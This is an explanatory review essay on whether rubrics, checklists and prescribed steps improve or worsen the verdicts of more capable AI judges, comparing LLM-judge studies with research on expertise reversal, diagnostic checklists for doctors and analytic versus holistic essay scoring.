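# Do rubrics, checklists and step-by-step prompts help or hurt more capable AI judges?

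## What guidance, capability, help and harm mean for an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that grades, compares or checks outputs, usually those of other models. The people who run one usually give it a rubric (a written set of criteria, often with a description of each score level), a checklist of yes/no questions, a list of steps to follow, or a few examples of graded work. Researchers developed many of these aids for models much weaker than today's, and it is unclear whether they still improve the verdicts of stronger judges, make no difference, or do harm. Harm is worth taking seriously because education research has found that instruction that helps novices can make more knowledgeable learners do worse, an effect psychologists call expertise reversal.

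*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a checklist can change a judge's verdicts. The researchers invented twelve corporate cloud systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. In one system, a storage container of payroll files is open to the public, and nothing logs who reads it. One test report on this system names the open container but omits the missing log. The researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the full inventory and told it only to pass the report if it was correct and fail it otherwise. It passed the report, along with the eleven reports on the other systems that had the same kind of gap. The researchers then gave the same model six yes/no questions for each system, with the rule that a report passes only if every answer is yes. For the payroll report, the judge answered yes to five questions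 but no to the sixth, which asked whether the report flags the disabled logging, so the report failed. Across all twelve systems, the judge using the checklists failed every flawed report and still passed 95.8% of the correct ones.

Asgari and colleagues explain Sonnet's verdict by the fact that nobody had asked it to check for completeness. Every statement in the payroll report is true, and a reasonable reader could call such a report correct. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Sonnet was too weak to notice the omission. Sonnet had been given the inventory, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three judges in the experiment, still passed nine of the twelve incomplete reports under the bare instruction. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, passed ten. With only twelve reports, those differences mean little.

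### Where AI judges work

AI judges are most familiar from benchmarks. In HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and an AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts toward what scored well. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no program can do this for a research report, so a judge's verdict can supply the reward instead. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a third use, filtering machine-written training data.

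Companies also use AI judges on live systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners who had AI agents in service. Of the 31 who described their evaluation methods, 52% used AI judges and 74% relied on human review. Every interviewed team that used a judge also kept people involved. Typically, the judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and someone checked a random sample of the rest. The survey sample is small and dates from 2025, so the percentages are only rough.

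Human overseers cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so they rely on AI judges to read it for them. The judge's prompt is one of the few places where overseers can tell it what they want. If these instructions no longer matter for strong judges, overseers can skip writing them. If they make strong judges worse, overseers who write them carefully are weakening their own checks, and the damage spreads beyond the verdict itself. A wrong verdict may become a training reward or a monitoring signal, as Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about rubrics. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, they expect rubrics to remain the "enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior" as models improve. Whether they are right depends on which part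 of a rubric helps the judge.

### Kinds of guidance

An AI judge J takes an output x and some context C and returns a verdict, ŷ = J(x, C) (You et al.). Guidance is whatever C contains beyond the task itself. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, starts from the observation that one model with two different rubrics is in effect two different evaluators. An accuracy figure for "a judge" therefore describes a model together with its guidance.

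The cloud-storage case can illustrate the main kinds. Some of the entries come from the experiment and others are invented for comparison.

| Kind of guidance | In the cloud-storage case | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria | Rate groundedness, completeness and actionability | Standard |
| Checklist | Six yes/no questions about this system | Standard |
| Aggregation rule | Pass only if all six answers are yes | Standard |
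| Separate scoring | Settle each question before giving a verdict | Procedure |
| Prescribed steps | List the weaknesses in the inventory, then look for each in the report | Procedure |
| Graded examples | Earlier reports with an analyst's pass or fail | Standard, plus procedure if the analyst's reasoning is included |
| Reference answer | A model report that names both problems | Subject knowledge, sometimes the standard |

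Separate scoring has a technical name, analytic scoring, and its opposite is holistic scoring, in which the judge gives one overall verdict with or without criteria in view. Analytic scores need an aggregation rule to turn them into a result. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives the usual weighted average:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

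Here cⱼ is how well the output meets criterion j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The rule for combining these scores decides what counts as acceptable. Good work elsewhere can make up for a missed security problem under a weighted average, but not under an all-must-pass rule.

### Standard and procedure

The last column of the table distinguishes the standard from a procedure, which matters for much of the later evidence. The standard is what counts as good or acceptable work on a task, as set by the people whose judgment the AI judge is supposed to match. A procedure is an instruction on how to reach a verdict.

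Some instructions help a judge do the task, and others tell it what the client wants. A judge that read, remembered and reasoned perfectly would not need "list the weaknesses before you read the report", but it could still need "a report need not recommend a fix". In the experiment of Asgari and colleagues, a correct report could leave out recommendations, while the checklists that Opus drafted by itself often required them. Both positions are sensible, and even a perfect judge couldn't work out from the inventory which one the client holds.

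Real prompts usually mix standards with procedure. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares three versions of a prompt for choosing between two responses. The plain version tells the judge to pick the better or correct one. The "strict" version changes the standard by making any material error grounds for rejection. The "evidence-first" version has the judge check factual support and compliance with instructions before choosing. This mostly changes the procedure, but it also suggests that those two qualities matter most.

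Step-by-step prompts for a judge could be confused with what Chen and colleagues call process-level rubrics, which assess the intermediate steps of the model under evaluation. These rubrics are part of the standard the judge applies and do not tell it how to carry out the evaluation, just as requiring students to show valid working does not tell an examiner how to mark.

Worked examples are hard to classify because they show a verdict and may also show how someone reached it. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) studied search results that assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, had graded for relevance from 0 to 3. The written guidelines reserve grade 2 for passages with some answer, possibly an unclear one, and careful readers can disagree about how unclear is too unclear. The researchers had a language model write a small grading program for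 each search topic. In one version, they also showed the model up to 16 passages with the assessors' grades. The passages came without reasons for the grades, so they conveyed almost only the standard the assessors had applied.

The labels in the cloud experiment gave even less information, only a pass or fail for each report. One correct report failed Opus's draft checklist, partly because the report recommended no remedy. Its "pass" label was enough to show that remedies were optional. After one revision of the checklist based on 36 labelled reports, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to above 80%.

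A judge shown a graded example that includes the grader's notes may learn the grader's threshold, and may also copy the order in which the grader checked things. An experimenter can separate these two effects by deleting the notes and keeping the grades.

How much a reference answer helps a more capable judge depends on what the judge lacks. According to Wolfe, one known weakness of AI judges is that they struggle to grade answers to questions they cannot solve themselves. A reference answer to a mathematics problem makes up for that missing ability, so it should help less once the judge can solve the problem unaided. When several answers are defensible but the examiner accepts only one, the reference answer shows the judge which one, and a judge that is better at mathematics gains as much from this as one that is worse.

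This suggests that as judges improve, prescribed procedures should become less useful, while information about the standard should remain useful. The first part could be wrong if strong models still skip checks on very long outputs unless told to do them. The second could be wrong because a strong model might have seen enough similar work in training to guess the standard correctly from the task alone.

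### What "more capable" can mean

An AI judge's capability could mean how large it is, how recent it is, whether it reasons before answering, or how skilled it is in the subject it is judging. These often go together, but not always.

Peng and colleagues gave 18 models a long piece of AI work and a single criterion, and asked whether the work met it. Their score averages a model's success rates on met and unmet criteria. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 94.7 and GPT-5.4 came fifth with 91.4. On transcripts of coding agents, GPT-5.4 came first with 89.4 and Gemini scored 86.5. Size didn't reliably predict scores either. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 71.6 on the coding transcripts, just above the 70.8 of a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family. That model activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so which of the two is larger depends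 on whether you count total or active parameters. All of these models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, but size alone would be no better at predicting the rankings of newer models.

A newer model also does not always work better in an existing set-up. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept running old models because their prompts and evaluations depended on the behavior of a particular version and broke after an upgrade.

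The effect of reasoning before answering is easier to isolate, because reasoning can be switched on and off in some models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes hurt, in some cases because the judge considered irrelevant points. These models are small, and the size of the effect may differ in large ones. Step-by-step reasoning is procedure when the prompt asks for it, but part of the model's capability when developers have trained the model to do it. A judge that already reasons at length has little to gain from being told to think step by step.

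Stronger models can do better on one measure of judging skill and worse on another. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studies judges that check whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. Stronger models agreed more with human graders, but their scores also depended more on the label shown beside each match, which is a weakness in a judge whose job is to check that label. The study reports this pattern but leaves open whether stronger judges are more biased. Claims about "more capable judges" should therefore specify which capability they refer to.

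### Three claims about the gain from guidance

For a judge of capability c, the guidance gain is

G(c) = A₁(c) − A₀(c)

where A₁ is the judge's accuracy with the guidance and A₀ its accuracy on the same items without it. A₀ is the unguided baseline. Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of reasoning with the same subtraction.

People who say that strong judges have outgrown rubrics may mean that the gain G shrinks as capability c rises, that it reaches zero, or that it turns negative. Only the third is a reversal. A small gain can still justify guidance that takes little effort. If G is zero, the guidance is wasted effort, and if G is negative, it should be removed.

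A single study of reasoning can find a smaller benefit, no benefit and possible harm in larger models. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reports that reasoning helped small models more than large ones. At around 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 showed no significant gain, while Qwen3-VL improved on reasoning tasks and got slightly worse on open-ended ones. That slight decline is at most a hint that the benefit turns into harm as models grow.

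To show a reversal, a study must find that the same guidance helps weaker judges and harms stronger ones. A negative gain alone is not enough. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that simple model-written rubrics could make a judge less accurate than it was with no rubric, but perhaps those rubrics were bad and would mislead any judge.

A smaller gain for a more capable judge does not by itself show that guidance is less effective, because a better judge has fewer errors to remove. Suppose some guidance eliminates a third of any judge's errors. A judge that is right 60% of the time makes 40 errors in every 100 verdicts, so the guidance removes 13.3 of them and raises accuracy to 73.3%. A judge that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors, so the guidance removes 3.3 and raises accuracy to 93.3%. G is three quarters smaller for the second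 judge, even though the guidance removes the same share of errors. Dividing the gain by the baseline error rate, G / (1 − A₀), gives one third for both judges.

In practice the ceiling is often below 100%, because the human labels contain mistakes and close calls. On research reports in the study by Peng and colleagues, the human reference score against the final agreed labels was 94.5, and the best model had already reached 94.7.

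The ceiling alone cannot make the gain negative, but guidance can lower accuracy if it also spoils a small, fixed share of the judge's right verdicts. Suppose it still corrects a third of the wrong verdicts but spoils 5% of the right ones. The 60% judge gains 13.3 points and loses 3, a net gain of 10.3. The 90% judge gains 3.3 and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.2. With these numbers, guidance starts to hurt at baselines above about 87%. This can happen even if the guidance doesn't clash with how the stronger judge reasons, because that judge has more right verdicts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

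### How studies score a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a reference label, is the simplest measure. The label usually comes from people, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that human evaluators can be more biased than the models.

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless, even when the labels are perfect. Using one set of checklists that Opus drafted for Asgari and colleagues, the judge passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so it failed nearly everything. Its accuracy is 89% when 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52% when half are, about the same as a coin toss.

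The remedy is to report two numbers, the share of correct work the judge passes and the share of flawed work it catches. Their average is balanced accuracy, the basis of the scores in the study by Peng and colleagues. The first number is the true-positive rate, and the second is one minus the false-positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses true-positive and false-positive rates to describe a judge's reliability. A lenient judge tends to pass work that should fail, so it scores low on the second number. Sonnet, for example, passed every correct report under the bare instruction but caught none of the incomplete ones.

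Chance-corrected agreement deals with a related problem. Two graders who each pass 95% of items at random will agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On kappa, the random graders score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The two groups of human annotators in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of items, nearly the same rate as the random pair, but their kappa was 0.808 because they would have agreed on only about half the items by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle graded scales, where confusing a 2 with a 3 is a smaller mistake than confusing a 0 with a 3.

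When all that matters is which system is better, rank correlation can compare the order of systems under a judge's grades with their order under human grades. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. In the search study by Agichtein and colleagues, tau between the rankings from the programs' grades and the official rankings ran from 0.87 to 0.94. Ignoring ties, that means they agreed on roughly 93 to 97 of every 100 pairs. A judge that marks everything one grade too low can rank systems perfectly and still have a poor alpha, so guidance that corrects its harshness would raise alpha and leave tau unchanged.

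## Why instruction that helps novices can hold back experts

The worry that guidance could harm a strong AI judge comes from research on expertise reversal, which psychologists have studied in human learners since the mid-1990s. They usually explain the effect with cognitive load theory, an account of how the limits of human memory affect learning.

### How help turns into extra work

According to the theory, working memory holds only a few new items at a time. People get around this limit with schemas, organized pieces of knowledge in long-term memory that let them treat many details as one. For example, an electrician can recognize a dozen connected symbols in a diagram as a motor starter, while a novice has to take in each symbol separately. The schema also directs attention, because someone who recognizes the circuit knows which contact to check first.

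Beginners without a schema have to search by trial and error, which fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) describes guidance as a partial substitute for the missing schema, since it tells beginners exactly how to handle the situation. Learners who already have the schema can get the same directions from memory, but they still have to read the guidance and check it against what they know, which takes working memory away from the task. If the guidance conflicts with their schema, they also have to reconcile the two.

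The theory predicts that guidance hurts experts when it repeats or contradicts what they know and they cannot easily skip it. In one study in Kalyuga's review, fifth-graders understood a text better when each difficult word had its definition printed directly above it, while university students did better with a glossary at the end, which they could leave unread. For people with partial knowledge, Kalyuga recommends guidance on only the unfamiliar parts of a task, with learners relying on their own knowledge for the rest.

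### The wiring-diagram experiment

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published one of the first demonstrations of this effect in 1998. They taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams, comparing diagrams that had written explanations within them, next to the parts described, with diagrams alone. They tested the trainees, gave them all the same intensive training, and repeated the comparison as the trainees' knowledge grew.

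At first, the explanations helped a great deal. The group that had them averaged 1.67 standard deviations higher than the group with the bare diagram on a test of how the circuits operate and how to troubleshoot them, and 1.89 higher on a fault-finding test. This advantage shrank after the first round of training, and after further training the bare-diagram group was ahead by 0.44 and 0.88 standard deviations. Trainees also rated the bare diagram as easier to process, which fits the theory's claim that the text had become a burden.

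Each of these figures comes from at most 30 trainees, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the design is stronger in one way than that of many later studies, which compare novices with a separate group of experts who may also differ from them in age or ability. Here the researchers changed the trainees' own knowledge, and the effect changed sign.

Other experiments in the same series produced weaker results. When trainees learned to write programs for relay circuits, worked examples beat problem-solving practice by 0.90 at the start and by 0.23 after training, so the advantage shrank but did not reverse. The difficulty of the material also matters. When middle-school students worked with two gas properties at a time in a chemistry simulation, pictures such as a burner for temperature helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When they worked with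 all three at once, the pictures helped both groups. Kalyuga attributes this to the harder version overloading everyone.

### The average across studies

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled the results of this research in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, reports that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high support than with low support. Learners with more prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations worse with high support.

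If scores follow a bell curve, the average low-knowledge learner with high support outscored about 69% of similar learners with low support. Among high-knowledge learners, the average one with low support outscored about 67% of those with high support. Both effects are moderate. The benefit to low-knowledge learners was much smaller than the novices' gains in the wiring experiment. High support actually lowered high-knowledge learners' scores, by about as much as on one of the two wiring tests after training (−0.44). The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and the humanities. Much of what AI judges grade is prose, so the human effect may be weakest in the subjects closest to their work.

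High support often replaces a task instead of adding help to it, so the figure of −0.428 does not measure the harm of added help alone. In many of the experiments that Kalyuga reviews, one group studied worked examples while the other solved problems, so the learners with more support also got less practice. The wiring experiment isolates the effect of added help better, because both groups had the same diagram and only one had the text. An AI judge that receives a rubric still sees the whole output and has to reach a verdict, so its situation is closer to the wiring experiment than to the experiments with worked examples.

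### Learning to diagnose

Medical and teacher education are a closer parallel to judging, because a doctor reading test results and a teacher assessing a pupil's understanding both weigh evidence and reach a conclusion. *Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education* (Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2019) pooled 35 experiments on training this skill, with 3,472 participants. Instructional support improved diagnosis by 0.39 standard deviations on average. Learners with little professional knowledge gained 0.48, while those with more still gained 0.27.

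The gains varied with the type of support:

| Type of support | Gain with low prior knowledge | Gain with high prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of solved cases or modeled behavior | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Playing a role, such as the doctor | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Prompts and hints | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Pauses for reflection | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Examples follow the pattern that expertise reversal predicts, although the 0.18 estimate comes from only six experiments and its confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.67. Prompts and reflection show the opposite pattern, with larger gains for more knowledgeable learners, but those differences are not statistically significant. Most experiments also combined several types of support, so it is hard to attribute the effects to any one type.

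Chernikova and colleagues conclude that their data do not establish expertise reversal. They suggest that support holds back advanced learners when it replaces diagnosing, and helps when it assists them as they diagnose. In one of the 35 experiments, for example, the 152 participants had high prior knowledge and studied examples without making diagnoses themselves, and the effect of the support was −0.40. But the average effect across all five experiments in which knowledgeable learners did no problem-solving was −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero.

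This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it still needs a separate test. But it would explain much of the disagreement between the two meta-analyses, because many of the comparisons that support expertise reversal are between studying solutions and working on problems.

### The argument from learners to judges

Applied to AI judges, the case against guidance has three premises:

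1. A strong judge already has the knowledge that the guidance contains.
2. Guidance that repeats this knowledge costs the judge something.
3. The cost is greater than whatever benefit remains.

If all three hold, the guidance gain is negative for strong judges. If only the first holds, the gain falls to about zero.

### Does a strong judge already know what the guidance says?

The experts in these studies are experts in something narrow. By Kalyuga's definition, even a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. The wiring trainees became experts within weeks on the same type of diagram that the explanations described, so the explanations were almost certain to become redundant. An AI judge's capability is much broader, but a broadly capable judge may still not know what is in a particular rubric.

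A capable judge often already has the subject knowledge that instructions supply, as when it is given the reference answer to a mathematics problem it can solve itself. It also knows many of the procedures, since it can usually describe a sensible way to check a report.

The premise that a capable judge is already an expert is weakest for the standard the judge has to apply. For example, Opus wrongly required remedies in the checklists it drafted for Asgari and colleagues, and knowing more about cloud security would not have corrected the mistake. A judge can be an expert on the subject but know little about the client. Kalyuga's advice for partial knowledge then applies, which is to give guidance only on the unfamiliar part.

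If an examination board has published its mark schemes for decades, a model may have learned from them how strict the board's examiners are. A rubric that repeats the scheme would then be redundant. But a model is unlikely to have learned a company's private threshold for an acceptable incident report, so a rubric that states it would still add information.

### Does redundant guidance cost a model anything?

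Needless guidance can harm human learners in at least three ways, two of which have no clear counterpart in an AI judge. The first is that it can reduce motivation. Learning and the Brain mentions the theory that extra support reduces an expert's sense of autonomy, and Kalyuga adds that overload can discourage people.

The second reason is that instruction can deprive experts of useful practice. In an experiment that Kalyuga describes, McNamara and colleagues gave readers a science text either with or without additional explanations. Readers who knew the subject did better on problem-solving and inference questions after reading the version without them. McNamara interprets this to mean that the missing explanations made them think harder. On questions about what the text stated, the fuller version helped both readers who knew the subject and those who didn't. An AI judge does not need to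 learn from the report it grades, so it loses nothing when a correct rubric saves it the work of figuring something out.

Most of the studies behind expertise reversal measure learning, or what people can do after instruction. An AI judge has its guidance in view while it works, like a student in an open-book exam. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) extends the idea to performance, noting that medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than experienced doctors do. That finding does not show that guidance makes experts perform worse.

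The third drawback, the load on working memory, is central to the theory. A language model has no human working memory. The rubric and the report both stay in its context, the text it can draw on as it produces each word, so reading one does not push out the other. Guidance could still interfere in other ways. Anything in the context can influence the verdict, including criteria irrelevant to the case. A long rubric is more likely to contain conflicting instructions, such as "fail any report with an omission" and "disregard minor omissions", with no rule for which takes priority. A prescribed order of work may also be worse than the one the judge would have followed without it.

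These are reasons to expect harm from guidance, but they don't measure it. They also differ from the human mechanism. In people, the harm comes from expertise itself, because a novice has no schema for the guidance to overlap with. Long or contradictory instructions could confuse a weak model just as easily as a strong one, and perhaps more easily. Guidance would help weak judges and hurt strong ones only if the weak judges gained enough from it to outweigh the confusion and the strong judges did not.

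Length alone may not be the problem either. In *ClickSight* (2026), language models interpreted records of students' clicks in two online learning environments. In one, a simulated chemistry laboratory, the models scored lower on longer records, although those records may be harder to interpret. Adding a count of each action made the prompt longer, yet it raised the models' scores and reduced the drop on longer records. Expert-written guidance helped less. In the other environment, no form of guidance made a significant difference. The models were interpreting behavior, not judging work, but the results suggest that the content of the added text matters more than the amount.

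### Is the cost greater than the benefit?

Doctors who use a checklist while reading a test have guidance at hand as they work, as an AI judge does. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, looked for expertise reversal in 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years' experience of reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The fellows read 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way. They then rechecked six unaided and the other six with a five-item checklist, which included calculating the heart rate and scanning the whole strip to confirm the rhythm.

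Unaided rechecking reduced errors from 148 to 145, and the checklist reduced them from 134 to 108. The checklist improved 19 of 89 readings and made four worse, while unaided rechecking improved eight and made seven worse. A checklist can therefore be well worth using even if it makes some good readings worse. The fellows took longer with the checklist (63 seconds versus 35) but did not report significantly more mental effort.

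The researchers expected the fellows to do worse if they knew about the checklist before they began reading, because it might disrupt their own methods. When the fellows read six new ECGs this way, they made 1.08 errors per reading, compared with 1.58 in the usual readings. This comparison is weaker because the ECGs were different and came last, but it shows no sign that the checklist hurt performance. The fellows also said they already took a checklist-like approach to about two-thirds of the ECGs they read.

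A cardiology fellow would already have known every item on that list. By the first premise the checklist was redundant, yet it removed about a fifth of the errors. People can know a step and still skip it, and experts may be especially prone to this. *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014) cites earlier work in which experts were more likely than novices to overlook data, but less likely to form a faulty hypothesis. A capable AI judge could likewise explain why completeness matters and still not check for it.

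The 2014 study gave the same checklist to people at three levels of experience. Each read ten ECGs and then checked the readings against six questions. The 16 novices made an average of 32.4 errors and fixed 2.6 of them, the 20 intermediates made 30.5 and fixed 1.6, and the eight experts made 16.5 and fixed 0.5. The experts had fewer errors to fix, but they also fixed a smaller share, 3.0% against 8.0% for the novices. The differences between groups are not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the benefit shrinks with expertise. The experts' figure is imprecise enough that it could also reflect no benefit or even slight harm. The experts spent about 20 seconds on the checklist and the novices about 80, so the experts may have skimmed the items they considered settled.

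A checklist's contents seem to matter more than the instruction to be careful. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 advanced medical students to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Students who worked without help were right 49% of the time. Those told to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered were right 53% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Others received the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. They were right 75% of the time when the list included the correct diagnosis and 43% when it did not, which is not significantly worse than working without help.

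Both versions of the list made the students more confident. On a scale from 10 to 100, average confidence was 59 with no list, 73 when the list included the right diagnosis and 68 when it didn't. An incomplete checklist might have the same effect on an AI judge. That would be a particular problem at the companies Pan and colleagues surveyed, where experts typically reviewed the responses that the judge had given low confidence scores.

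Other medical studies have mixed results. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) found that a checklist of key features corrected 0.27 errors per ECG, while a general prompt to reanalyze the ECG corrected 0.04. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) found that neither a checklist about cognitive biases nor one about medical knowledge reduced errors overall, though they may have helped novices. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* reports no significant benefit for pediatricians who screened children's ECGs for signs of dangerous heart conditions. It suggests that a brief checklist may not make up for missing expertise. This is nearly the opposite of expertise reversal, because the guidance would help only people who already know enough to apply it. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled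 26 studies of such aids and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

The third premise therefore has little support when people can consult the guidance while they perform the task. Experts may benefit less than novices, but these studies do not show that guidance makes them perform worse.

### What to expect of AI judges

A procedure should lose its value once a judge performs its steps on the work at hand without being told. The cardiology fellows in the ECG studies benefited from steps they had known for years, so even strong judges may need procedures. An overseer therefore cannot infer that a judge performs a step from its ability to describe it.

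Telling even a capable judge what standard to apply should help as long as the judge cannot work it out from the task. This is consistent with cognitive load theory, in which guidance can hold experts back when it overlaps with what they already know. A judge does not already know a client's unstated preference.

The chemistry simulation suggests that expertise depends on the item as well as the judge. A model that needs no help judging a two-page report may miss things in a transcript of several hundred pages, where a list of steps it didn't need for the report could be useful. If so, a study that tests strong judges only on short, easy items would underestimate how much procedures help.

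Chernikova and colleagues' explanation suggests that guidance, if it harms strong judges at all, is more likely to do so when it replaces their own assessment, for instance by reducing the verdict to a fixed set of yes/no answers, than when they can see the criteria and still weigh the work as a whole. Research on people makes such harm plausible but not likely enough to assume, so the reversal that some researchers claim to have found in GPT models must be judged on its own evidence.

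## Criterion-by-criterion and overall scoring by human raters

Examiners disagreed about rubrics long before AI judges existed. Some prefer analytic scoring, which gives each criterion a separate score, and others prefer a single holistic mark. Many of the raters in these studies are trained teachers or examiners, so the results are relevant to whether structure still helps people who already know the subject. Markers also have to combine several observations into a single grade, a step that the checklist studies in medicine barely cover.

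### One essay scored both ways

Taiwan's college entrance examination center has a rubric that makes the difference easy to see. As Liu explains in *Holistic Scoring Based on Analytic Features*, it divides 20 points among five features of an essay. The center also has bands for overall marks, from "very poor" (0 to 4) to "excellent" (19 to 20). Suppose a student learning English has to propose a way to reduce food waste and writes this (the essay and its scores are invented):

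> Our school waste too much food. On Friday the kitchen cook for 400 students, but 90 is already go home at lunch. Because they have bus to the village. The school has a list of who take the bus, so it can cook 90 meals less. In the school of my sister they do this, and now the bins is almost empty. We should try it too.

A rater using the five features might score it as follows:

| Feature | Maximum | What the rater notes | Score |
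|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | A clear claim, a cause and a workable remedy | 5 |
| Organization | 5 | Problem, explanation and proposal in order, but an abrupt ending | 4 |
| Grammar and rhetoric | 4 | Many agreement errors and a sentence fragment | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 4 | Clear but plain | 3 |
| Mechanics | 2 | Correct punctuation and capital letters | 2 |
| Total | 20 | | 16 |

A total of 16 falls in the second-highest band, which runs from 15 to 18.

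A holistic rater gives only the mark out of 20. Two such raters could notice everything the table lists and still disagree, because each has to decide how much the grammar matters. If one gives grammar 60% of the weight and splits the rest equally among the other features, the essay gets 13, which is "good to average". If the other gives content 60% instead, the essay gets 18. The raters don't have to write these weights down, and they could use different ones for the next essay.

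The center combines the two methods. Its raters score sample essays feature by feature, then give only overall marks in the real examination. They can go back to the feature descriptions when unsure.

### Which method makes raters agree more?

A Swedish experiment gives the clearest result in favor of grading each task separately. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly split 24 teachers into two groups that graded the same four students, 12-year-olds learning English who had each completed four writing tasks. Thirteen teachers graded the texts task by task over a semester and then used those grades to decide on a final one. The other 11 received all 16 texts at once and gave each student only a final grade.

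Pairs of teachers who graded task by task gave a student the same final grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs who graded everything together. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for the first group and 0.41 for the second.

Jönsson and Balan call the task-by-task method analytic, but it splits the work by assignment, and teachers still gave each text a single grade. Their experiment therefore does not test separate scores for criteria such as grammar and content. With only four students, the exact percentages could easily have been different. The task-by-task teachers had also read every text before the final grading session, so some of their advantage may come from having seen the work twice.

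In their written reasons, both groups of teachers mentioned much the same qualities in the students' writing. They also ranked the students in nearly the same order, and two teachers were within one grade of each other at least 90% of the time under either method. The teachers mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but gave different grades for them. As Jönsson and Balan suggest, they may have weighted the criteria differently, like the two raters of the food-waste essay.

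Studies that do separate the criteria have conflicting results. In 1998, Klein and colleagues compared criterion-by-criterion (analytic) scoring with overall scoring on school science tasks. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) reports that Klein's team found analytic scores more reliable, though they took longer to assign, and that the two kinds of score were very highly correlated.

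Liu found the opposite for reliability. Twelve raters with at least five years' experience at the Taiwanese center scored 300 examination essays, using each method on different essays. Two raters' overall marks correlated at 0.81, and their totals from the five features at 0.75. Marking 50 essays took an average of 54 minutes with overall marks and 78 minutes by feature. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007), four teachers in Tunisia used both kinds of scale, and they also agreed more on overall scores than on scores by feature.

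Training may account for some of these differences. Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, trained ten raters at a Turkish university to give 36 essays overall scores, then trained them again three weeks later to score the same essays by criterion. The two methods were about equally reliable, and all ten raters preferred overall scoring. Because every rater did the overall scoring first, any benefit from practice would have gone to the criterion scores, which makes the result for overall scoring a little more impressive.

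High agreement does not always mean good marking, though. Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, studied 31 teachers who were mostly new to the job and had no training in marking essays. Those who gave an overall score had no written rubric, yet their scores correlated at 0.775, higher than the scores of teachers who used a rubric with eight criteria. The two groups marked different essays, which could explain part of the gap. But untrained raters can also agree because they all respond to the same superficial feature. According to a comparison of the two methods that Liu reproduces from a textbook by Weigle, overall marks correlate with length and handwriting. Raters who all rewarded long essays would agree closely, but their scores would be wrong.

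Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, reviewed 63 studies from higher education and could not establish that any one rubric design works best, partly because many of the studies describe their rubrics too vaguely to compare. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) also calls the evidence on criterion-by-criterion and overall scoring mixed and inconclusive.

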